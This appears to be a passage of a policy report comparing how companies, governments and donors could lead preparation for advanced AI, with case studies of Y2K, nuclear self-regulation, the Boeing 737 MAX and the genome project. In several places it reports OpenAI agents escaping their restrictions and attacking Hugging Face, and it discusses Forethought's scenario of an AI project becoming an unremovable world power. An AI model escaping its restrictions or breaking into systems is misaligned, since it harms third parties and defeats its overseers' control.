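- The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or, with some exceptions, give other shareholders a vote on directors.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
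- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the business, but he can attend its board meetings and see whatever its directors see.

On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's business may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance those interests with their own company's mission.

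| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Body above the board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it appoints | Four of seven | All |
| Power over a release | Indirect, by changing the board | Direct, through its safety committee |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance the public purpose, the people affected and shareholders' money | Consider the mission alone |
| Separation from the company | Trustees hold no financial stake | All but two of the Foundation's directors may also sit on the company's board |

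On paper the Foundation is the stronger of the two bodies, but the last row shows a serious weakness. The attorneys general required only that two of the Foundation's directors be off the business's board within a year. Everyone else can sit on both. Those who do could approve a risky plan for the company and then review it for the Foundation. OpenAI has to train them each year in their separate duties, but the conflict remains even if the training reminds them of it.

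Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't show whether the Foundation has real control, because the company had its own reasons to stop. The safety committee has powers over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded precautions in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but its power to halt a release would not have covered the internal research model behind most of that attack.

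The Foundation answers to the attorneys general. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Foundation directors must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The company must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. A court in San Francisco settles disputes and neither side can end the agreement alone, so it is much firmer than a voluntary pledge.

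The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. He also has no say in whether OpenAI releases a particular model. Good information may be scarce too. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the nonprofit's tax forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI serves its mission (WTOP carried the report). The forms record what the nonprofit gives away, but the bigger question is whether OpenAI's technology benefits people.

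Voters have an indirect say, because both states elect their attorneys general. Under Delaware law, the attorney general, elected in a state of about a million people, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its power to remove a chief executive once, when it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but gave the public hardly any detail.

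Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. After a law firm's review, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

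OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to fire Sam Altman, but they could not make the decision last because the company was worth little without its staff. Employees and an investor overruled the people who were legally in charge. If the directors were wrong about Altman, the staff corrected a bad decision, but if they were right, the board's check on him failed when OpenAI needed it.

The 2025 agreements preserve the Foundation's legal powers, but they couldn't stop the staff from walking out again. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they tried to remove a popular founder. A board would have a better chance if it could publish convincing evidence and name a successor the staff would accept. Both are easier after a visible accident than when only a few people have recognised the danger.

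### How far voters and courts can correct a government

An elected government faces the most serious consequences of the three candidates. Voters can remove it, a legislature can refuse it money, and courts can cancel its orders, sometimes quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not authorized the seizure. A president who tried to take over an AI company without authority from Congress could face the same objection.

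Elections are a less precise way to correct a leader, because they come every few years and people vote on every issue at once. Someone who dislikes a government's AI policy may still vote for that government because of its policies on taxes or immigration. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters ignored preparedness spending suggests that a government could neglect preparation for years without losing votes. People in other countries might also suffer from its mistakes, but they can't vote it out.

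Secrecy weakens information, the third step of the test. A government might have good reason to classify a study of how well a model designs weapons. But voters can't judge a decision they don't know about, and a legislator who learns of it in a closed briefing can't tell them. Closed committees and independent inspectors help if officials give them the full evidence.

Emergency powers let a government act first and account for its actions afterwards. In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress failed to override him. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 came three days after its release, which left little time for anyone to question them beforehand. That speed could save lives in a real crisis, so the important safeguard is for emergency powers to expire on a set date unless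 the legislature votes to renew them.

### Donors and the case against big philanthropy

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation is a form of private power that fits badly in a democracy. A foundation has no customers or voters to punish its mistakes. Its grantees could criticize it, but may hold back because they want another grant. It can also last forever, following the wishes of a donor who died long ago.

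Reich also objects that the public helps pay for a donor's gift. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor has $100 million of shares that cost her almost nothing, and that tax is 20 per cent on gains and 35 per cent on income. If she sells the shares, she keeps $80 million. If she gives them to a foundation, she pays no tax on the gain and can deduct $100 million from her other income, if she has that much, which saves her $35 million. Compared with selling, the gift costs her $45 million and the treasury $55 million, but she alone decides what to support. If she would never have sold the shares, the treasury loses only the $35 million.

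He doesn't want to abolish foundations, however. He thinks they can be valuable because they don't have to please anyone. A foundation can pay for an uncertain experiment over many years, and if it works, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it. Foundations also support things a majority doesn't want, so the state isn't the only judge of what is good for society.

Coefficient's early funding for AI safety fits this defence well. The defence is much weaker when donors pay to shape laws directly, because voters are no longer choosing freely among tested ideas. It also assumes that donors test ideas and the public makes the final choice, which gives donors a smaller role than leading preparation.

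Donors have also paid for staff inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded mainly by Coefficient, was placing AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paying their salaries. Critics worried that a billionaire's money was shifting Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also feared that the resulting rules might favour leading AI companies with ties to the same circle.

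The usual reply is that Congress has too few technical experts and that fellows answer to the office they join. The practice also dates back to at least 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began a fellowship that still sends scientists to Congress. This is a good answer to the charge that donors give the fellows orders, but it is weaker on selection, because whoever recruits the fellows decides which kinds of expert a busy office can get for free. Publishing who pays each fellow would help, and so would drawing the money from donors who disagree with one another. Berger's proposal to train specialists whom regulators later hire avoids most of the problem, because the government would choose and pay them itself.

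Donors can also reply that they need less accountability because they have less power, since nobody has to accept a grant. That argument is fair in a field with many funders, but less so in AI safety, which depends heavily on one. Tax and charity officials can act against a donor who breaks the law, but not against one who legally backs the wrong projects for ten years.

### Whom the public trusts

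None of the three groups can claim a mandate from opinion polls. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and found that 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

The answer also depends on which government people have in mind. In early 2025 Pew asked 28,333 adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The low trust in the United States is a difficulty for plans in which it leads on behalf of its allies. Neither survey asked about philanthropists, and both came before the attack on Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed.

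Trust doesn't measure competence. Someone may distrust an AI company's motives and still think it understands the technology best. Few people have heard of METR, so a poll would reveal little about how well it tests models. Poll answers about a government may mostly reflect whether people voted for it. Low trust still matters, because people are less likely to follow instructions in an emergency from someone they doubt.

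### A leader nobody could remove

Every check described so far depends on the leader remaining weak enough to correct. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a four-step argument for how the leader could become too powerful for that.

1. Someone builds AGI and succeeds in making it obey. They have to decide whose word is final when its written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
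2. The AGI improves itself so quickly that the project is soon far ahead of everyone else.
3. The project uses its lead to automate the economy, build an army, disarm other powers or stop them from developing AI of their own.
4. Any power that others still have is then the project's to give or withhold, so it has become a world government in practice.

If a company develops advanced AI first, its chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. The Trust could then do little, because it can only appoint directors, and the chief executive would no longer obey the board. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would hold power over the world.

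Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become impossible to remove, because its government has much greater force, can watch what it is doing and can take it over. No one has that power over a government, although other countries might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. Despite the greater risk, Forethought favours a government-led project. It reasons that democracies have at least some experience of controlling political power, and that a government would probably seize a successful company anyway, in a hurry and without involving its allies.

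Several of the premises look doubtful now. OpenAI's agents have repeatedly escaped their restrictions, so a developer can't assume that its AI will obey. If it doesn't, nobody will be in charge, which is worse. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which is a large change but not enough to put the company beyond everyone's reach. No company is far ahead, either. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026.

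Forethought's scenario also requires a project that can manage without outsiders. Anthropic is far from that, because it buys enormous amounts of computing from suppliers that could cut it off. This dependence is the best reason for doubting the argument today, but it might not last. A Manhattan-style project, or Bostrom's AGI Corp with its government-assisted lead, would deliberately concentrate AI. Outsiders would also have to notice the danger in time, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its own agents had broken into another company.

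A weaker version of the argument applies even without an intelligence explosion. Leaders depend on other people to carry out their decisions. OpenAI's staff could reverse the board's decision in 2023 because the company couldn't operate without them. Soldiers and officials can refuse an unlawful order because leaders depend on them too. As AI takes over more of these people's work, threatening to stop working becomes less effective, and a president or chief executive becomes harder to resist, even if rivals are close behind.

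Forethought's main remedy is to have several democracies run the project together, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Forethought would not include every country, because it argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters far more than going from there to eight billion, and that the United States would probably refuse to share power so widely. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. People elsewhere would receive benefits and reassurances but could not vote to remove the leader.

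Each member would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the United States' voting power per person. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become badly unfair as populations changed.

It would also make the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did. But a project that already dominated the world could refuse to renegotiate. The other members would need to keep control of something the project still depended on at that point, such as the factories that make its chips.

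## Comparisons: the Year 2000 bug, nuclear power and aircraft certification

Companies have led preparation for danger before, with governments in different supporting roles. Before the year 2000, American firms repaired their own computers while the federal government coordinated the work. After a reactor accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another, backed by a public regulator. In aviation, the regulator let Boeing employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

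### The Year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so 1998 became 98. In January 2000, many programs would read 00 as 1900 and might treat a new credit card as a century out of date. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) recalls that Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan told Congress he had written such programs himself and never thought they would last more than a few years.

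No central body could fix the Year 2000 bug, because each organisation had its own faulty code. Each had to list its systems, test them, and repair or replace the ones that failed. Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion of that.

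A firm whose payroll system stopped would bear most of the loss itself, so its interests matched society's more closely than an AI developer's do. Outsiders also pressed firms to prepare. Auditors warned clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company that hadn't checked its critical systems. Visa prepared to fine banks whose card machines rejected expiry dates in 2000, and the Securities and Exchange Commission took action against brokers who failed to report how ready they were.

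President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. It set up more than 20 working groups, each led by a federal agency and including the industry's trade associations. The Senate committee concluded that there was too little time to regulate from the top down, except in industries such as finance that already had strong regulators.

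Many firms were afraid to share what they knew. If a company told its customers that a product would work and it then failed, they might sue. In October 1998 Congress passed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which gave firms three main protections:

- **Statements:** A firm that made a false statement about its readiness was generally liable only if it had known the statement was false, meant to deceive or been reckless. Someone suing also had to meet a high standard of proof.
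- **Cooperation:** Competitors could work together on the problem without breaking competition law, until July 2001.
- **Answers to the government:** When an agency made a special request for information, it could not publish a firm's answers or use them in a civil case without the firm's consent.

Regulators kept their powers to demand information, and companies couldn't use the exemption from competition law to fix prices or output. A similar law for AI could let developers share test results and warnings, but it might not let them agree to slow down, because a joint limit on training could count as fixing output.

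### Whether the repairs were necessary

Hundreds of systems failed in January 2000, but their owners fixed most of them quickly. Thomas lists many worse failures that testing prevented. In 1998, a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut down the reactor. When Chrysler ran the same test at a car factory, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out.

One of the most serious faults that nobody caught was in a program that nine British hospitals used. It miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

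Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on the Year 2000 bug was wasted. Italy did much less than the English-speaking countries, and its official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Yet Italy had few failures, as did small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared. Quiggin thinks organisations should have repaired in advance only the few systems that could never be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest if they failed.

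Italy still spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States, according to estimates quoted by Thomas. Telephone lines are a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. Italy probably also got more for its money. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but only a few cents later, once programmers had automated tools. Late starters could also learn from earlier tests which equipment was safe to ignore.

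This reply explains only part of the difference. The estimates cover a single year, and the United States had started earlier, so the gap in total spending was probably wider. The same index was $318 in Sweden and $2 in Bulgaria, and Bulgaria had no disaster either. The Senate committee suggests that multinational companies repaired systems in the countries where they operated, and that some organisations simply turned their clocks back. Both explanations are plausible, but the committee didn't measure how many failures either practice prevented.

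The best evidence for Quiggin's view comes from chips built into equipment such as lifts and factory machinery. In early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. By the end of the year, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Thomas's examples still justify testing a reactor or an air-defence missile. I think repairs to critical systems were worth paying for, but much of the checking of ordinary equipment was not.

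Nobody knows how the $100 billion was split between the two, because neither the American nor the Australian government did a proper cost-benefit study afterwards. The main witnesses also have their own past work or claims to defend. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the bug, and Quiggin had called the danger exaggerated before 2000.

Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is useful even if he exaggerates the waste. A manager who argued for waiting would take the blame if a system failed, but would get little credit for saving money. American juries also tend to be hard on companies that knowingly ignore a small risk. Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward governments for preparing, but with the Year 2000 bug, the fear of blame and lawsuits made companies prepare, perhaps too much. Quiggin suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against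 the consensus.

Engineers preparing for the Year 2000 bug knew what the fault was and when it would matter, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. AI developers don't know when a dangerous ability will appear, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. Companies also gained nothing by leaving the bug in their systems, whereas an AI company that skips precautions may get ahead of its rivals.

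### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that before the accident, many utility executives had treated a nuclear plant like a coal plant, watching its output and leaving others to run it.

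A panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new safety body, and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the classic account of how INPO changed the industry. The operators were hostages of each other because another accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them. Well-run companies therefore had a reason to care how badly others were run.

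INPO turned that shared interest into pressure on individual companies in several steps:

1. **Inspection.** INPO visits each plant about every two years, using some inspectors on loan from other operators. Around 2010 this meant 104 reactors run by 26 utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.
2. **Grading.** It gives the plant a numerical grade and delivers the criticism to the chief executive in person.
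3. **Ranking.** Once a year, the industry's chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, as described in Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.
4. **Insurance.** The grade affects what the operator pays the industry's collective insurer.
5. **Escalation.** If a company doesn't improve, INPO can take formal action with the support of its board, which consists of nuclear executives. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut a plant or delay opening one until they had fixed a problem, World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported.

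The insurance rules give operators another reason to watch one another. Reddy explains in a newsletter on AI liability that the Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute if a major accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. But the National Academies pointed out that the operators' total liability is limited, so they still cannot see the risk as the public does.

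INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. That power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment. The president resigned, the chairman retired early, and the plant stayed closed until 1989. Peer pressure helped to remove the managers, but only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

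A regulator can also rely too heavily on a body like INPO. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman insisted any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

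### What INPO achieved

American reactors became much more reliable. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one in 2000. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

INPO's annual budget had reached roughly $100 million by 2010, or about $1 million per reactor. Operators spent far more on the improvements, but many of these recovered some of their cost by reducing unplanned shutdowns, which lose utilities money.

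It's hard to say how much of the change INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators bought control-room simulators and trained their staff better. From the late 1990s, deregulation moved many reactors to specialist companies that made more money when a plant ran without interruption. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to use as a comparison. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant can keep running with a serious hidden fault.

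In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant delay an inspection partly to spare its owner the cost. INPO's record is therefore good evidence that an industry can improve itself under supervision, but weaker evidence that it will find every serious danger.

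Ellis, a former head of INPO, says confidentiality is one reason INPO works, presumably because operators admit more when the public can't hear them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the grades. The separate auditors under the White House Accord would have no common set of grades for ranking AI companies, even in private.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use examples from nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary safety bodies can be useful for frontier AI. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which every major American developer except xAI has joined. According to Lawfare, it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had no legal authority either, but its members needed the Nuclear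 Regulatory Commission's permission to operate.

AI companies also compete more directly than nuclear operators did. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so one could teach another how to avoid an accident without losing customers to it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same people. A disaster at either company could bring stricter rules for both, so each has a reason to want the other to be safe, but each also benefits when the other falls behind.

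### Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, and for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking on its behalf.

Until 2009, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers to act for it, and they dealt directly with its specialists. That year it authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing began choosing and managing the people who acted for the FAA. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw this Boeing unit, which had about 1,500 employees. Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

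Boeing was in a hurry because its rival Airbus was selling a more efficient version of its A320. The MAX was an update of an older aircraft, and part of its appeal was that existing 737 pilots would need little extra training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training.

The new engines made the plane handle differently, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it seemed to be pointing too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could make it push the plane towards the ground repeatedly.

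The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the expansion. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about that test, but congressional investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

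In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

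#### What the inquiries found

In findings published in September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed commercial pressure, wrong assumptions about pilots, and Boeing's concealment of information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the responding Boeing employees who did the FAA's work reported undue pressure.

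A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators had reached a similar view a year earlier. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly, and saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, but a jury later acquitted him.

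The flight recorders leave little doubt that MCAS pushed both planes down. The role of delegation is less certain. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated sensor and mistakes by maintenance staff and crew. And the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation alone didn't cause the crashes, but in this case it put people who knew of the danger under managers who were trying to finish the plane.

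Boeing's direct costs from the 737 MAX disaster exceeded $20 billion, and US airlines couldn't fly the plane for 20 months. The company had a strong financial reason to avoid such a disaster. But making companies pay for harm works only if their managers think the harm is likely enough to worry about, and Boeing's managers apparently did not.

#### What Congress changed

Three weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020 it largely reversed course:

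- The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf.
- It must check the assumptions behind a critical new system, including how pilots will react, before it delegates the approval.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and face penalties for hiding it.
- Managers may not interfere with employees doing the FAA's work, and whistleblowers have stronger protection.

Congress kept delegation because the FAA still needed the manufacturers' engineers. The law didn't fix all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that hold it in place. Nobody died, and the fault was in manufacturing rather than certification, but investigators again criticised both Boeing's controls and the FAA's oversight.

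The comparison is discouraging for AI in one respect, because Boeing failed under much stricter rules than any American AI developer faces. The FAA had to approve the aircraft before an airline could use it, and had long-established standards for judging it. An aircraft crash is also obvious and leaves a recording, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI was slow to trace to its own agents. But delegation in aviation usually involves technology that engineers understand well, so the MCAS failure may not be typical of what a regulator and a company can achieve together.

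### When company-led preparation held

The cases differ on a few conditions that seem to explain much of how they turned out.

| Condition | Year 2000 bug | Nuclear power after 1979 | Boeing 737 MAX | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a company gain by cutting corners? | Hardly, beyond saving the cost of repairs | Some savings, but few customers to win | Yes, by selling against Airbus | Yes, by releasing a better model first |
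| Who checked the work? | The firm, its auditors and its customers | Other operators and the NRC | Mostly Boeing's own employees | The developer, and outsiders it invites |
| Did the checker learn about problems? | Usually, because the 1998 law made sharing safer | Usually, with exceptions such as Davis-Besse | No, on the points that mattered most | Only what the company finds and shares, unless the law compels more |
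| Who could stop the company? | Existing regulators, in some industries | The NRC | The FAA | The EU in its own market; in the United States, courts and emergency orders |
| Could anyone test whether a fix worked? | Yes, by changing the date | Mostly, after decades of experience | Yes, but Boeing relied on wrong assumptions | Only in part |

Three cases can't prove which condition matters most. But the Year 2000 repairs and the improvement in nuclear power count against the view that companies always neglect safety when they run it themselves, and the MAX counts against the view that a strong regulator makes delegation safe. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but it had handed most of the checking to people whose managers wanted the plane approved.

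Governments would find competition the hardest condition to change in AI, but they could change how companies are inspected much sooner. Inspectors could come from outside the company, as INPO's do, and report to someone who can stop the work, as the NRC can. Companies would have to give up control over who inspects them and what the inspectors may see. Governments would not need to know more about AI than the companies do, since the NRC also relies heavily on the operators' knowledge.

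## Comparisons: the human genome, pandemic preparedness and nuclear security

Philanthropists have also shared the lead in large public efforts. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, agreed to pay for a third of the sequencing of the human genome. With the Gates Foundation and several governments, Wellcome later founded an organisation that was funding COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020. A nonprofit started by Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, helped remove bomb-grade uranium from Yugoslavia. Governments took part in all three efforts, so these cases are better evidence of what donors add to a government's work than of what donors would do alone.

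### The race for the human genome

A genome is an organism's complete set of genetic instructions, and sequencing it means working out the order of the chemical letters in its DNA. The US government launched the Human Genome Project in 1990, aiming to finish by 2005. The project is a useful comparison for AI because a company and a public effort competed over a powerful technology and disagreed about who should control the result. It differs in that it wasn't preparation for a danger.

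In May 1998 Perkin-Elmer, which made laboratory instruments, said it would spend $200 million over three years to sequence the genome with the scientist Craig Venter. BioWorld reported that their company, later called Celera, planned to sell the data and patent some of the genes. Within days, Wellcome raised the share of the genome it would fund from a sixth to a third. The Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998) puts the extra money at £110 million over seven years, for a total of £205 million. Wellcome also said it was ready to challenge patents based on DNA sequence alone.

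The increase came to about £16 million a year, or roughly $26 million at the time. The US government spent $303.8 million on its genome programme in 1998, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*, though much of that went on other organisms, new technology and the study of ethical questions. Wellcome's money was much less than the government's, but it arrived sooner. The American budget rose by only 4 per cent the following year.

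Wellcome could also change when it paid. The Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999) describes how the project's leaders brought forward their target for a working draft from 2001 to 2000. Wellcome released £48 million over 12 months so that the centre, a laboratory near Cambridge, could hire more staff to help meet the new date.

The two sides published their drafts together in February 2001. Celera stopped at the draft, while the public project finished in April 2003, more than two years ahead of schedule. It cost the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ*.

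It is hard to say how much of that speed was due to Wellcome. Many observers thought Celera's arrival made the public project hurry, so the company deserves some of the credit for its rival's success. The dates show, at most, that Wellcome let the public project respond quickly to Celera.

### The Bermuda rules

Wellcome may have had more influence through the conditions on its grants. In February 1996, two years before Celera existed, it sponsored a meeting in Bermuda for the leaders of the main sequencing laboratories. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces how the meeting produced a rule for sharing data. Each laboratory would post any stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 letters on its website, errors included, preferably every day. It would send finished sequences to public databases immediately. American policy had previously allowed six months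 before release.

Two biologists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had already worked this way on the genome of a tiny worm. Daily sharing helped laboratories avoid repeating one another's work and showed who was falling behind. It also made genes that nobody understood harder to patent, because a published sequence no longer counted as new.

Other scientists had reasonable objections. Maynard Olson, a geneticist, said a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machines were working properly. Venter thought it unwise to release unreviewed data. In practice, centres applied the rule loosely, and in 1997 some still released data only once a quarter.

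Wellcome made the rule a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996, and the NIH adopted a similar one. Together they paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing, which gave them power over countries they didn't fund. Germany's research ministry, for example, had promised a group of German companies three months' privileged access to data from its national programme. In March 1997 two senior American officials wrote to the ministry that, if it kept such restrictions, Germany would not be taking part in the Human Genome Project. By the following year the ministry had exempted its genome sequencers from the arrangement. In 1998 the same two officials and a Wellcome executive sent a similar letter to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a leading Japanese molecular biologist. Japan's science agency let its scientists follow the rule but never formally adopted it.

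A charity and a government agency set an international rule in about two years without a treaty. The rule worked because scientists badly wanted to belong to the project. It never applied to Celera, which didn't want to join.

At least one company, the drug maker Merck, also wanted gene data to be public. It paid Waterston's laboratory to publish fragments of genes within 48 hours, because it feared that other firms' patents would obstruct its own research and stood to lose more if a rival owned the data than if everyone had it. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences.

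### What Celera's restrictions did to later research

Between 2001 and 2003 Celera held the only sequence of some genes. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew the public project would release the same sequences by 2003.

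Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured how these restrictions affected research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had at first been available only from Celera. For each gene she counted the scientific papers linking it to a disease or other trait, and checked whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. She then made three comparisons:

1. **Celera's genes against others sequenced in the same year.** By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each and the others had 2.1. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes were used in a test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. But the public project had deliberately gone after some medically important genes first, so the ones left to Celera may have been less promising anyway.
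2. **Each gene against itself.** Research on a gene increased once it became public. This comparison removes any permanent difference between promising and unpromising genes.
3. **Celera's genes against one another.** The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it would fall in. Scientists knew less about the second group for years afterwards, as if the extra year of restrictions had cost them a year of research that they never made up.

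Williams concludes that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. The third comparison is the most convincing because the two groups of genes were so similar to begin with.

Her result doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, since competition from the company may have brought all genetic research forward. It also doesn't extend to every kind of ownership. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. The results may differ because a patent has to disclose the invention, while Celera sold access to its data under contract.

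The genome case suggests that whoever pays for research should settle the terms of access before anyone knows what the results will be worth. But it is a poor guide to AI, partly because AI costs far more. Wellcome's £205 million was more than Celera's backers had planned to spend, so a charity could match the company. No philanthropist could match what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing.

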